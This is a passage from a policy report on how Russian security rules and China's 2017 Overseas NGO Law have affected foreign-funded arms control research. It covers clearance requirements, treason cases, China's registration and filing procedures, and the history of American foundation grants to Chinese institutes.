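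The FSB was already supervising research. Since 1993 researchers had needed approval to publish work of military or industrial significance, and in May 2015 Putin extended the requirement to "new products", as Guinnessy (2015) reported in *Physics Today*. Researchers who wrote in English also had to translate their papers into Russian so that the FSB could read them. While the clearance bill was in parliament, Moscow State University tightened its own checks on publications and talks. T-invariant's *Don’t leave room 663* describes a May 2025 order under which staff who did not comply could lose their bonuses and stipends.

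T-invariant, an independent outlet on Russian science, expects clearance to change how universities handle every foreign contact. Its *Research Troops* (2025) warns that officials could treat even an article in an international journal as sharing information. The published rules don't say this explicitly, but a cautious university administrator may still apply them that way, since approving a paper brings them no benefit and could bring a lot of trouble.

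### What has happened to researchers

The best available estimate, based on publication records, is that Russia was losing about 0.8 percent of its active researchers a year to migration, across nearly all fields (Lovakov 2025). That is slow compared with the collapse of the 1990s, but it leaves out people who gave up research and stayed in Russia.

*Frontlines and faultlines* (Ding, 2026), which cites this estimate, examined more than 1.5 million publications linked to Russian institutions between 2000 and 2023. It found significant departures after both the first fighting in Ukraine in 2014 and the full-scale invasion of 2022. Co-authorship between Russia and the West declined, while links with neighbouring countries grew.

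Ding's method captures recent departures poorly. The sample includes only people who had published from Russia before 2014, so it leaves out younger researchers. The study counts scholars as "departed" only if none of their later papers lists a Russian affiliation, so someone who published from Moscow in 2018 and fled in 2022 would not qualify. The study also ends before the clearance rule existed.

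More importantly, these studies measure the combined effect of the war, sanctions and the restrictions. Co-authorship could fall because a German university stopped working with Russian partners in 2022, or because a Russian physicist was afraid to answer emails. The figures also cover all of science, with no separate category for arms control, so they cannot show how much the FSB list or the new offences contributed.

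Evidence of self-censorship is closer in time to the rules but consists of individual cases. Four days after the FSB published its 2021 list, Soldiers' Mothers of St. Petersburg, which had defended conscripts for more than two decades, said it was ending its work because of the FSB's restrictions, according to RFE/RL. The space blogger Katya Pavlushchenko stopped covering Russian space activities because civilian and military work in space were so close that "you never know if you have stepped on a minefield", she said, according to Gizmodo. Both gave the list as their reason, so these cases are better evidence of its effect than any national statistic. Neither case involved an arms control researcher, though their subjects overlap with arms control.

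The evidence on think tanks is mainly predictions. *Russia Reform Monitor No. 2490* (Berman and Flaherty, 2021) quotes *The Guardian*'s view that the list would send a "chilling message" to experts who publish on the military. Times Higher Education's *Russian ‘foreign agent’ rules are chilling academic freedom* suggests that scholars might come to see foreign grants as toxic. Both predictions are reasonable but hard to check, because researchers who censor themselves have good reason not to say so.

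Universities have also put pressure on staff without using these laws. The Moscow Times' *ФСБ начала составлять «черные списки» нелояльных Путину ученых в российских вузах* (September 2026) summarised T-invariant's interviews with current and former academics. They described FSB officers calling in scholars for talks, and universities refusing to renew the contracts of people on unofficial lists of the "unreliable". Several had worked at St Petersburg State University.

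One said a person could get off the list by withdrawing their signature from an anti-war letter and either donating to a fund for veterans of the war or lecturing for a state-backed educational society. He refused and lost his job. These accounts come from people harmed by the practice and do not show how common it is, but they describe a way to remove a specialist that would not appear in any register or court record.

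Treason prosecutions are the most serious evidence that Russian rules reach individual researchers. Charter 97's *Russian Scientists Banned From Working With Foreigners* (2025) names five scientists from the Siberian Branch of the Russian Academy of Sciences whom the authorities charged with treason: Anatoly Maslov, Alexander Shiplyuk, Dmitry Kolker, Valery Zvegintsev and Vladislav Galkin. Charter 97 is a Belarusian opposition outlet, but The Moscow Times also describes a wave of treason arrests and convictions among scientists working on hypersonic missiles. These five cases are not a full count, and they do not show how likely any one researcher is to be prosecuted.

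Investigators accused Maslov, Shiplyuk and Kolker of passing classified data to China, the same country as in Danilov's case twenty years earlier. Russian academicians told *Vedomosti* that China and India were now their most productive partners. A Russian scientist who replaces American contacts with Chinese ones may get a project approved more easily, but investigators accused these three men even though Russia and China had good relations.

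## How China's Overseas NGO Law works

China's Overseas NGO Law requires an overseas NGO to either register a permanent office with the police or file a single project lasting up to a year with them before it starts work on the mainland or pays anyone there to work for it. The standing committee of the national legislature adopted the law on 28 April 2016, and it took effect on 1 January 2017. If an NGO neither registers nor files, the police can punish both the NGO and Chinese researchers who knowingly take its money.

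### Who counts as an overseas NGO, and why the police are in charge

Article 2 of the law covers foundations, social groups, think tanks and other nonprofit, nongovernmental organisations with legal status outside the mainland, including those from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. This definition includes grantmakers like Carnegie Corporation of New York and think tanks like the Carnegie Endowment. It excludes foreign companies because they are not nonprofits. ChinaFile, an online magazine, publishes the Chinese text alongside an English translation.

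Before 2017 the Ministry of Civil Affairs, which registers China's own nonprofits, was also responsible for foreign ones, but according to ChinaFile only 29 had offices registered with it in 2015. Some reports suggested that the new law would affect more than 7,000 organisations. Most foreign NGOs operated in a legal grey area, and many had registered as companies. The government therefore had an ordinary administrative reason to want a new law, since it may not have known which foreign groups were working in the country.

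China chose to treat foreign NGOs mainly as a security matter. The Communist Party had been stressing the need to regulate them since October 2013, and the law is one of several from those years, along with the National Security Law and the Counter-terrorism Law. The China Project's *How China regulates foreign non-governmental organizations* (2019) reports that the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, won a bureaucratic contest to manage the new system. Article 6 makes the ministry and the provincial police the registration authorities.

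Article 5 bars overseas NGOs from endangering China's unity, security or ethnic harmony, or harming its national interests. It also bars them from carrying out or funding political, profit-making or illegal religious activities. The law does not define "political", so arms control institutes face much the same doubt about whether their work counts as political as they did under Russia's foreign-agent law.

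Article 3 lists fields in which overseas NGOs may work, including education, science and technology, health, the environment and disaster relief. The list does not include security or foreign policy, but a subject is not illegal just because Article 3 leaves it out. The Chinese original includes the word *deng*, roughly "and so on", although the English translation makes the list look complete.

### Opening a representative office

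To qualify for a representative office, an overseas NGO must have existed and done real work abroad for at least two years. It must also be able to bear civil liability, and its charter must set out aims that benefit the public (Article 10). In November 2018, a Beijing police official told a meeting of foreign NGOs that some applicants had met every other requirement, including having a state sponsor, but failed because their charters did not mention public benefit (quoted in ChinaFile's guide to registration).

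Getting a sponsor is usually harder than getting the charter right. Under Article 11, an NGO needs the consent of a sponsor, called a professional supervisory unit, before it can apply to the police. The sponsor is a ministry, a provincial department or a quasi-official body, normally one that works in the same field as the NGO. The law sets no deadline for its answer and no standard for its decision. Some of these bodies never reply, even to NGOs they have worked with before. Potential sponsors have little reason to agree, since they take on some responsibility for what the NGO does. Nine years after the law took effect, Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (April 2026) still described finding a sponsor as the main bottleneck.

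Once it has this consent, the NGO has 30 days to apply to the provincial police, who then have 60 days to decide (Article 12). A registered office has to repeat the following cycle every year:

- By 31 December it sends its supervisory unit a plan for the next year, including projects and budgets. Within ten days of the unit's approval, it files the plan with the police (Article 19).
- By 31 January it sends the unit a report on the past year with audited accounts. By 31 March it sends the report and the unit's comments to the police for an annual inspection, and it also has to publish the report on a police website (Article 31).

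The office must keep to its registered subject and area (Article 18) and report the names of its staff (Article 27). It may not raise money on the mainland (Article 21). ChinaFile's guide adds that the office needs an official receipt for every payment, from a grant to a grantee's coffee, and has to hire Chinese staff through a local agency. A large foundation can absorb the cost of complying, but a small think tank that holds two workshops a year in China probably can't justify it.

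### Filing a temporary activity

An overseas NGO without an office can carry out a temporary activity with a Chinese partner. Article 16 limits the partners to state bodies, mass organisations, public institutions and social organisations. Public universities and state research institutes are public institutions, so they qualify. Companies do not, which rules out many of China's more independent groups. The *China Philanthropy Law Report* (International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, 2024) estimates that one to two thirds of grassroots nonprofits cannot register as nonprofits, and instead register as businesses or work without registration.

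The Chinese partner does most of the paperwork. It gets whatever approvals state rules require and files with the police where it is based at least 15 days before the activity begins (Article 17). The filing must include the NGO's proof of legal status, a written agreement, a description of the activity, the budget and the source of the money. The funds go through the partner's bank account, with separate books (Article 22). Both sides report to the police within 30 days after the activity ends (Article 30).

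A temporary activity can last up to a year, after which the partner has to file again. This limit covers every temporary activity, since the Chinese text puts it in a separate paragraph, but the English translation makes it seem to apply only to disaster relief and other emergencies.

Formally, the partner only has to notify the police and does not need their permission. But ICNL reports that the police sometimes ask for more information or do not accept the filing, which amounts to a refusal. They can also stop a filed activity if they think it breaches Article 5. This route still suits a one-off project much better than opening an office, because the NGO doesn't need its own professional supervisory unit.

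### Funding outside the two routes

Article 9 bars an overseas NGO that has neither registered nor filed from working on the mainland, or from commissioning or funding any organisation or individual there to work for it, whether directly or in disguise. The article sets no minimum amount, so a New York foundation that had neither registered nor filed would very likely be breaking the law if it paid a physicist in Beijing $2,000 to write a paper on missile defence.

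The law does not define disguised funding. A foundation could not avoid the law by sending money through an affiliate in Hong Kong, because the affiliate is an overseas NGO too. The answer is less clear when a foundation gives general support to an American university, which spends some of it on a joint project with a Chinese university. Officials would have good grounds to call the grant disguised funding if the foundation had picked the Chinese researchers and set their task, but a much weaker case if it had no say in the project.

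Article 32 also bars Chinese organisations and individuals from accepting commissions or funding from an overseas NGO that has neither registered nor filed.

| Conduct | Who is liable | Penalty | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the rules on scope, accounts or reporting | The office, the NGO or its Chinese partner | Warning, suspension or confiscation; in serious cases, loss of registration or a ban on the activity | 45 |
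| Working or funding without registration or filing | Those directly responsible | Warning; in serious cases, up to 10 days' detention | 46 |
| Knowingly cooperating with such an NGO or taking its money | The Chinese organisation or individual | The same | 46 |
| Political activity, illegally obtaining state secrets, or spreading information that endangers national security | The NGO and those directly responsible | Loss of registration or a ban on the activity; up to 15 days' detention if the conduct is not a crime | 47 |

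The police can also confiscate illegal gains in the two cases under Article 46, and under Article 52, conduct that also breaks the criminal law can be prosecuted. A Chinese recipient is liable under Article 46 only if it knowingly cooperates, but the police list registered offices and filed activities online, so few institutes could convincingly claim ignorance.

Ten days' detention is light compared with the four years in prison that Russia now allows for affiliation with an undesirable organisation, but other consequences may matter more. An NGO that loses its registration or has its activity banned cannot return for five years, and the ministry can put one that commits the offences in Article 47 on an "unwelcome" list with no stated time limit (Article 48). ICNL warns that Chinese organisations that work with NGOs outside the two routes face a higher risk of government scrutiny or closure.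 The police can question anyone connected with a case, copy their documents and look into their bank accounts (Articles 41 and 42). A police interview about foreign money could do lasting damage to a researcher in a state institute, even without a penalty.

Since September 2024, the amended Charity Law has required Chinese charities to disclose in their annual reports any cooperation with overseas organisations and individuals. According to ICNL's country note, registered Chinese nonprofits must also report international contacts and seek approval for foreign visits, cooperation and donations.

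### The exception for schools, hospitals and scientific bodies

Article 53 exempts some exchanges from the registration system. If a foreign school, hospital, research institute in natural science or engineering, or academic organisation works with a mainland body of any of these types, other state rules apply instead. This may be the most useful provision in the law for scientists, but its wording is unclear in several ways.

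Some points are reasonably clear. Foundations and policy think tanks are not on the list, so a foundation cannot use the exception in its own name. Both sides must be on the list, so a foreign university working with a Chinese charity still has to file. Exempt bodies are still bound by Article 5. A breach brings "legal liability" in the Chinese text, but "criminal liability" in the English translation.

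It is less clear whether the two sides must be the same kind of body. ChinaFile's guide reads the exception as covering exchanges between organisations "of the same type", such as two schools, but that phrase isn't in the article itself. The article lists the same kinds of bodies for the foreign and mainland sides, so a foreign university could arguably work with a Chinese physics institute under the exception. A cautious administrator would want the local police or the education authorities to confirm this first.

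For arms control, the main uncertainty is which academic organisations the exception covers. The English translation has a comma between the natural science and engineering institutes and the academic organisations, so it seems to cover any academic organisation. The Chinese text has no punctuation there, so "natural science and engineering" could describe the academic organisations as well as the institutes. The exception would then cover a physics society but not an association of political scientists. It covers universities whatever the subject, because they count as schools.

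The article also doesn't mention money. "Exchange and cooperation" could include a joint research budget, but a university that merely passed on a foundation's grant would risk being accused of disguised funding.

### An arms control workshop in Beijing

Suppose a New York foundation with no office in China wants to pay for a workshop on how to verify the dismantling of nuclear warheads. A public university in Beijing agrees to host it on 15 and 16 June. The foundation is not on the Article 53 list, and opening an office for a two-day event would make no sense, so the university has to file the workshop as a temporary activity.

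| Who | What they have to do | Whether they can stop the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| The university | Sign an agreement, receive the money in its own account and submit the filing by 31 May | Yes, by declining |
| The authority that approves the university's foreign cooperation | Issue an approval document; the law does not name this authority | Yes |
| The Beijing police | Receive the filing | Not formally, unless they find a breach of Article 5; in practice they can decline to accept the filing |
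| The foundation | Prove its legal status and the source of its funds, and report with the university by 16 July | Yes, by withdrawing |

If a registered Chinese association held the workshop instead, the association's own supervisory unit would also have to approve it, according to ICNL. A private consultancy could not be the partner. If the foundation already had an office in China, it would not need a partner, but it would normally have had to include the workshop in the plan it sent to its supervisory unit the previous December.

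Whether a session can go ahead depends on its subject as well as the paperwork. Measuring the neutrons from a warhead is easy to present as academic exchange, but whether China should disclose the size of its arsenal is closer to politics, and a university official may turn down a session on it without asking the police.

The official catalogue of permitted fields is of little help to the university with this. The police publish it under Article 34, along with a list of the state bodies that can sponsor work in each field. The first edition, for 2017, was translated by China Development Brief, which covers Chinese civil society. That edition has entries for mangroves, anti-doping and conflict diamonds, but none for national security, arms control or foreign policy. The nearest entries are academic exchange and joint research projects, where the Ministry of Education can act as sponsor, and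 science and technology exchange and cooperation, where the science ministry can.

The gap does not make the workshop illegal, because the catalogue describes itself as guidance and a temporary activity needs no professional supervisory unit. It is a much bigger problem for a foundation that wants a permanent office for arms control work, because the foundation would have to persuade a ministry to take responsibility for a subject outside its remit.

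A new edition of the list in 2019 slightly widened the options. It added "friendly exchanges with foreign countries" as a category and the Party's international department as a possible sponsor, according to an article by a Chinese lawyer on Conventus Law (2019). ChinaFile's *Professional Supervisory Units in 2019* (2019) found that some unlisted bodies also acted as sponsors, including a provincial foreign affairs office in Hunan and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a foreign policy think tank. An overseas NGO that works on security could reasonably approach bodies like these, although they are not obliged to reply.

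Provinces can issue their own catalogues. The Beijing Municipal Public Security Bureau reissued its catalogue in January 2021 and October 2024, so the workshop's organisers would need to check the October 2024 edition as well as the national catalogue.

### What the growing number of offices shows

The number of representative offices has risen steadily since 2017.

| Date | Offices | What the figure covers |
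|---|---|---|
| End of 2017 | 303 | All registrations in the first year |
| End of 2018 | 436 | All registrations in the first two years |
| May 2019 | 478 | Offices established so far |
| July 2022 | 611 | Offices after 46 deregistrations |
| March 2026 | 728 | Offices registered and still in existence |

The first two figures come from ChinaFile (2019), the next two from Conventus Law and ICNL, and the last from Morgan Lewis. Morgan Lewis also reports that 62 foreign NGOs registered new offices in 2025, the most in five years but only about a fifth of the first year's number. The total grew by about 32 offices a year between July 2022 and March 2026, so 2025 was a recovery after several slow years.

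Most of the growth has little to do with policy research. Trade and industry associations accounted for nearly 80 percent of the offices that opened in 2021, according to ChinaFile's *The Major Questions About China’s Foreign NGO Law Are Now Settled* (2022). The total doesn't distinguish between types of organization, but it is much easier for a commerce department to sponsor an association of foreign machinery makers than an arms control institute.

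Temporary activities increased from 509 in 2017 to 850 in 2018. Hong Kong groups carried out 48 percent of the 2018 activities and American groups 18 percent, or about 150. The total had reached 4,273 by July 2022, according to ICNL. About half of all temporary activities have been related to education.

These figures don't list security research separately. ChinaFile sorted offices and activities into 31 fields based on their descriptions on the police website. One field, "International relations/exchange", was fairly common among the offices that opened in 2017 and 2018, but it could include a sister-city programme as well as a nuclear dialogue. The statistics therefore don't rule out policy work, but they show no sign of a large amount of it.

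Refusals are even harder to count. In 2019 ChinaFile knew of no office application that the authorities had publicly rejected. An NGO without a sponsor cannot apply, and one that does apply may hear nothing for months.

### The official case and enforcement in practice

Officials present the law as both a safeguard and a service. Hao Yunhong, who then directed the police ministry's office for foreign NGOs, argued that the police had to be involved to stop these groups from harming national security or committing other crimes, according to The China Project. The law also promises to protect lawful activities (Article 4), reward outstanding contributions (Article 8) and provide "necessary assistance and services" (Article 33). The promised service is partly real, since annual inspections are free and some police offices have helped NGOs reassure nervous sponsors.

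Hao's argument is harder to test because he gave no examples of the crimes. If the aim is to know which foreign bodies pay for work in China, a public register of grants would achieve it without requiring a ministry to vouch for each NGO or the police to receive plans for every project in advance.

The law's first years were less severe than many people had feared. Holbig and Lang, in *China's Overseas NGO Law and the Future of International Civil Society*, drew on interviews and fieldwork from 2016 to 2020. They found that foreign NGOs did not leave en masse right away and that police were more accommodating than expected, but that the bureaucratic burden had grown a lot. Some of the damage came before the law took effect, when local partners limited or ended their cooperation to avoid police attention.

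Holbig and Lang distinguish between rules as written and rules as people actually apply them. They set out four possible futures:

- Everyone goes on ignoring the rules, as many had in the 1990s and early 2000s.
- The authorities enforce the law strictly everywhere.
- Enforcement varies, so some foreign NGOs adapt while others give way to Chinese organisations.
- Foreign NGOs gradually reorient their work around the Chinese state's own aims, including its ambitions abroad.

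They consider the first unlikely under Xi Jinping. They also find that China's international ambitions increasingly affect what foreign NGOs do, which fits the fourth. This matters for security research because an NGO could keep its office, staff and friendly relations with the police while quietly giving up any subject its sponsor disliked.

ChinaFile concluded in 2022 that the law's room for discretion was deliberate, which let local officials restrict which groups worked on which subjects without the central government having to write those limits into law. ICNL reports that police have pressed overseas NGOs to stop working with Chinese groups the police associate with rights issues, and have sometimes not accepted filings in such cases. Educational bodies and trade associations get better treatment.

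By late 2024, foreign NGOs were telling ICNL that approval was getting harder. Morgan Lewis, writing sixteen months later, describes a shift in parts of Shanghai from security towards service. Pudong, a large district of the city, has had an official scheme to match NGOs with sponsors since January 2025. The authorities in Lin-gang, a special zone within Pudong, have been able to sponsor technology and economic organisations themselves since January 2026. Both accounts can be right, because Shanghai is competing for trade and technology bodies, while ICNL also hears from humanitarian and development groups. A security institute would gain from the new policies only if Shanghai officials treated its work as technology.

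### Meetings abroad, espionage and state secrets

Holding the workshop in Singapore may not avoid the law. Article 2 applies it to activities on the mainland, but ICNL reports that several provincial police bureaus have also applied it to foreign organisations that pay for Chinese nonprofits to attend events abroad. Under this interpretation, a foundation that bought plane tickets for three experts from a Chinese association might have to register or file first. ICNL does not know how widely the police have adopted it. The interpretation is hard to reconcile with the law's text, but the Chinese experts would still have to deal with any local police who apply it.

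Two revised laws have since made contact with foreigners riskier for Chinese specialists, whether at home or abroad. The revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since 1 July 2023, extends the definition of espionage beyond stealing, buying or illegally providing state secrets and intelligence. It now also covers other "documents, data, materials and items" related to national security and interests, a phrase the law does not define. An exchange can count as espionage even if the foreigner involved does not work for an intelligence agency.

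Arms control specialists handle material like this every day. A Chinese researcher who sold a foreign institute a report on missile bases could face an accusation like the one against Igor Sutyagin in Russia, even if every fact in the report came from published sources. The accusation would be harder to rebut in China because Chinese law is worded more broadly. Russia's security service at least publishes a list of the unclassified topics it considers sensitive.

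The revised State Secrets Law, in force since 1 May 2024, added a category of "work secrets" that state bodies must protect. These are matters that state bodies come across in their work that aren't state secrets but could cause harm if disclosed. This matters for foreign funders because universities and state institutes are the most likely partners for security research. The university's secrecy office might reasonably ask to see every Chinese speaker's slides before the June workshop.

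A filing under the Overseas NGO Law does not protect against any of this. Article 43 gives the state security authorities their own role in supervising overseas NGOs, so a workshop whose filing the police have accepted can still lead to an espionage inquiry.

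## Western-funded arms control work in China before and after the 2017 law

American foundations had mostly stopped funding nuclear arms control work at Chinese institutes by the time China's Overseas NGO Law took effect in January 2017. The latest known grants of this kind ran out in 2013, so the law cannot have ended them. It may still have kept old donors from returning or discouraged new ones, but that is much harder to establish.

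### What the grants paid for

A few physicists with American training built up much of China's university work on arms control. Shen Dingli spent two years at Princeton, returned to Fudan University in Shanghai in 1991 and led a new programme on arms control and regional security. Li Bin, who had worked on nuclear arms control at Princeton and MIT, moved to Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2000 and set up China's first specialised training in the subject. *The Ford Foundation and the development of international relations in China* (Huo, Parmar and Perez Mena, 2026) uses Ford's archives to show how much American money supported both programmes.

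Ford paid for three international meetings at Fudan, including one on a limited nuclear-weapon-free zone in Northeast Asia. It also funded summer symposia on arms control at Tsinghua from 2002 to 2008. Tsinghua also held a winter course in 2008 for scholars from nearly thirty universities. Chinese government agencies, including the military and the nuclear weapons industry, used these programmes to train their officials and gradually set up their own arms control units.

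The MacArthur Foundation put more of its money into contacts between weapons scientists. The foundation's *Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics* lists eleven grants to this Beijing institute, starting in 1988. The institute hosted technical meetings where Chinese weapons scientists met colleagues from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the American nuclear weapons laboratories. The foundation believed these contacts had reinforced China's moratorium on nuclear tests and its decision to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. The foundation was judging its own work, but few other channels connected the Chinese and American laboratories.

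The MacArthur Foundation's effort peaked in autumn 2005, when the foundation announced seven grants worth just over $1 million and hoped to train 100 new technical specialists. According to the foundation, Peking University was to hire scientists to teach international security, and Beihang University was to study how clouds of space debris behave. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association received money for research on biological weapons.

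### The grants in order

The table lists known grants from the MacArthur, Ford and Hewlett foundations to Chinese institutions for work on arms control or regional security. End dates are approximate where the foundation reports only a year and a duration.

| Chinese recipient | Donor | Subject | Amount | Grants made | Last one ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan University, arms control programme | MacArthur | Arms control and regional security | $250,250 | 1994–1999 | 2002 |
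| Peking University, School of International Studies | MacArthur | Science and security | $150,000 | 2005 | 2007 |
| China Arms Control and Disarmament Association | MacArthur | Biological weapons | $100,000 | 2005 | 2007 |
| Beihang University | MacArthur | Space debris | $92,000 | 2005 | 2007 |
| Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics | MacArthur | Meetings of scientists | $730,400 | 1988–2005 | 2008 |
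| Tsinghua University, arms control programme | MacArthur | Training and research | $300,000 | 2001–2005 | 2008 |
| China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies | MacArthur | Nuclear strategies, smuggling networks | $260,000 | 2005–2008 | 2011 |
| Program for Science and National Security Studies | Ford | Nuclear arms control exchanges | $215,000 | 2007–2009 | August 2011 |
| Peking University, Center for International and Strategic Studies | MacArthur | Regional security | $2,100,000 | 2008–2011 | 2012 |
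| China Arms Control and Disarmament Association | Ford | Nonproliferation law | $60,000 | 2012 | February 2013 |
| China Institute of International Studies | Hewlett | US-China nuclear dialogue | $100,000 | 2012 | November 2013 |
| China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations | Ford | Asia-Pacific security | $166,000 | 2013 | September 2016 |

The list is probably incomplete, because a foundation can pay for a nuclear workshop out of a grant with a more general title. Still, most of these programmes lost their American funding at least five years before the law took effect.

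The grant totals can also mislead. MacArthur Foundation's *Tsinghua University Institute of International Studies* lists $645,000 in grants from 2001 to 2009, but $345,000 of that went to two academic journals, and the last grant for arms control itself dates from 2005. MacArthur Foundation's *Fudan University, Center for American Studies, Program on Arms Control* shows that Fudan's last grant was in 1999.

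MacArthur gave these Chinese institutions about $1.9 million, excluding $2.1 million for regional security. It gave the PIR Center in Moscow $3.4 million over a shorter period. The Chinese recipients were mostly state institutions with state salaries, so they would have survived losing a grant, but would have lost workshops, visiting fellows and trips abroad.

MacArthur seems to have changed its priorities in China in 2008, when it chose Peking University as one of three institutions to lead its Asia Security Initiative, a programme on regional cooperation and conflict prevention. MacArthur Foundation's *Peking University, Center for International & Strategic Studies* records the last grant, $450,000 for one year, in 2011. The initiative could include policy experts but was not designed to train physicists. The table lists only one nuclear grant from MacArthur to a Chinese institution after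 2005, also made in 2008. MacArthur Foundation's *China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies* describes it as $160,000 for Chinese experts to study the strategies of nuclear-armed states.

The Ford Foundation withdrew more explicitly. In 2007 it gave $105,000 for nuclear arms control conferences and exchanges to the Program for Science and National Security Studies, which MacArthur had supported through the applied physics institute. In 2009 Ford gave a further $110,000 for the same work and labelled the grant "final support".

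One later Ford project seems to have stopped early. In April 2012 the Ford Foundation gave the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association $60,000 for the "first phase" of several years of exchange with American experts on nonproliferation law. That phase ended in February 2013, and no second phase is known. Even early warning of the 2017 law is unlikely to explain this, because the Communist Party's push to regulate foreign NGOs began only in late 2013.

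Hewlett's funding ended around the start of that push. Hewlett Foundation's *The China Institute of International Studies* describes an unofficial dialogue with Stanford University that brought together nuclear weapons scientists, former officers and policy advisers. The Chinese host was affiliated with the foreign ministry. The last grant ran for sixteen months from July 2012. Hewlett later left the nuclear field entirely, which is a simpler explanation for the grant not being renewed than the 2017 law, which had not been drafted when the grant ended.

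The Ford grant that ended in September 2016 is the closest in time to the law, which the legislature had adopted that April. The law was unlikely to hurt the grant's recipient, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which a source cited by Huo and colleagues describes as the government's main civilian intelligence organ. Huo and colleagues list a 2015 grant of $192,681 for the same purpose, while the Ford Foundation lists $166,000 approved in October 2013. These are probably two records of one grant.

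### Did the law keep donors away?

American foundations have continued to lawfully fund the study of international relations in China since the 2017 law. The Ford Foundation, for example, gave Peking University's Centre for African Studies $650,000 between 2022 and 2024, and in June 2024 it gave the university's School of International Studies $200,000 for research on global governance and development. MacArthur had funded the same school in 2005, but to teach science and security.

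Carnegie Corporation of New York was funding dialogues with China through American institutions before the 2017 law, so these grants do not show that the law diverted money to those institutions. In 2017 it funded a US-China dialogue on the world economy through a Washington think tank, and another on Afghanistan through New York University, with the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences taking part. Carnegie Corporation's *Grants Database* lists both as renewals. Carnegie Corporation had also paid American universities to work with Russian partners in the 1990s.

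MacArthur also funded work through American intermediaries. Stanford Law School's *MacArthur Foundation awards CISAC $2.45 million to enhance nuclear security research* reports a grant partly for cooperation between American and Chinese scientists on securing China's nuclear programmes. In 2023 MacArthur gave the Stimson Center, a Washington institute, $75,000 for talks between retired American and Chinese officers (MacArthur Foundation, *Stimson Center*).

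A more recent grant pays for research about China without any evident Chinese partner. Carnegie Corporation's *Verification Research, Training and Information Centre (VERTIC)* records a two-year grant made in December 2025 to estimate from open sources how much fissile material China has produced for weapons. A researcher in Beijing would take a serious risk by joining such a project, more because of the espionage and state secrets laws than because of the Overseas NGO Law.

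The Overseas NGO Law probably matters most for small grants from donors without a Chinese office. In 2001 MacArthur could give Tsinghua $50,000 for arms control training over two years. A donor without an office would now need the university to file such a project with the police and file it again after a year. A foundation with a few million dollars to spend on nuclear issues worldwide might reasonably decide such a grant isn't worth the trouble.

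There is no known case of a donor that wanted to fund arms control work in China after 2017 and then gave up or was refused. Such a case would be needed to show that the law stopped someone, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the law did no harm, because Chinese officials can refuse an application by not answering it.

### The Ford Foundation's search for a sponsor

Ford had more to lose from the law than any other foundation in the table because it had run a Beijing office since 1988. China Development Brief's *Ford Foundation* describes the office as the first that an international nongovernmental organisation opened in Beijing. It operated under a special agreement with the State Council, China's cabinet, and its local counterpart was the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences.

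When the police published the list of eligible supervisory units in December 2016, the academy was not on it. Elizabeth Knup, who ran Ford's office, described the search for a sponsor in China Development Brief's *Our Registration Story*. The official catalogue covered most of Ford's subjects but divided them among different ministries. Ford wrote to several possible sponsors, but none could cover everything. Ford's president and vice president had already come to China to explain the foundation's history to officials. The Chinese People's Association for Friendship with Foreign Countries, a quasi-official body with a broad remit, eventually agreed to be the sponsor, and Ford registered on 30 June 2017.

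Knup called the process under the law clearer than in some other countries where Ford faced new rules, praised the police for their flexibility and urged other potential sponsors to "take a chance". She was speaking publicly, less than two months after registering, about officials whose goodwill her office needed, so she was unlikely to criticise them much. She did say that she hoped the system would also accommodate small organisations, few of which could send a president to Beijing to look for a sponsor.

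Ford had already stopped listing arms control among its priorities in China. In the same interview Knup named urban poverty, Chinese philanthropy and China's role in the world, including its overseas infrastructure programme, the Belt and Road Initiative. Ford Foundation's *China in the World* now puts the office's annual budget at $12 million, down from $13 million in early 2021. The programme covers Chinese philanthropy, impact investing, China's development projects abroad and "constructive" relations with the United States. It still funds US-China dialogue, but *China in the World* does not mention nuclear weapons.

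The friendship association may have influenced these choices, because Ford must submit its plans to the association every year. The programme also suits a government with growing ambitions abroad. But Knup said that Ford chose its subjects by listening to Chinese partners, as it had since the 1980s, and Ford's arms control work ended before it had a legal supervisor. The law may have made it harder for Ford to return to arms control without having caused it to leave.

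Ford now also faces pressure at home. On 27 October 2025, US senator Chuck Grassley (2025) asked the foundation about reports that it had given nearly $10 million to parts of the Chinese government between 2020 and 2024, and whether those grants were compatible with its tax-exempt status. The Washington Examiner's *Ford Foundation paid CCP allies millions to aid China's global influence operations* criticised grants to Tsinghua and Zhejiang universities because both do defence research. By that standard, MacArthur's grants to Chinese nuclear weapons scientists would look much worse. An American foundation considering such a grant today would have to consider how Congress might react, as well as the Chinese police.

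### The Carnegie–Tsinghua Center

The Carnegie Endowment, whose Moscow center Russia closed in 2022, opened a center in Beijing with Tsinghua University in 2010. Carnegie said the center was meant to bring Chinese and foreign experts together on global issues. Paul Haenle, a former White House official responsible for China, directed it, and the Tsinghua scholar Yan Xuetong chaired its management board until 2020. Haenle said the center had good relations with the Chinese agencies that shape decisions.

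The center kept working after the law took effect. Huo and colleagues report that Ford paid it to host a Track 1.5 dialogue on US-China relations in 2020 and that it received further money in 2021. It's unclear how the center satisfied the law. The exemption for schools and scientific bodies covers Tsinghua but not the Endowment, which is a think tank.

Its nuclear research also continued, with foreign money. In October 2020 Tong Zhao, one of the center's specialists, published *Practical Ways to Promote U.S.-China Arms Control Cooperation* (Zhao 2020), in which he thanked the foreign ministries of Germany, the Netherlands, Finland and Switzerland, Carnegie Corporation of New York and two smaller foundations. He suggested that China disclose more about the size of its arsenal, consider a clear halt to producing fissile material for weapons and refrain from a policy of launching its missiles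 before incoming warheads explode. He made equally specific demands of the United States, including talks on missile defence.

Almost four years after the 2017 law took effect, a Chinese specialist at a foreign think tank's Beijing center could still publish advice that the Chinese military might dislike. This is the best evidence that the law did not end Western-funded arms control expertise in China.

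The center's senior people have since left Beijing. The Endowment now calls its China programme Carnegie China and describes it as based in East Asia. Zhao works in Washington. Haenle is in Singapore, according to Caixin Global, and has a position at the National University there.

None of these accounts explains the moves. The Endowment publicly blamed the Russian government when it closed the Moscow center, but no comparable statement about Beijing is known. The law may have been a cause, but so may the pandemic, when China kept its borders largely closed for almost three years, and relations with the United States, which worsened throughout that time. Sunnylands, an American conference center, lists Haenle as an adjunct professor at Tsinghua as well as a researcher in Singapore, which suggests that the university did not break off relations with him.

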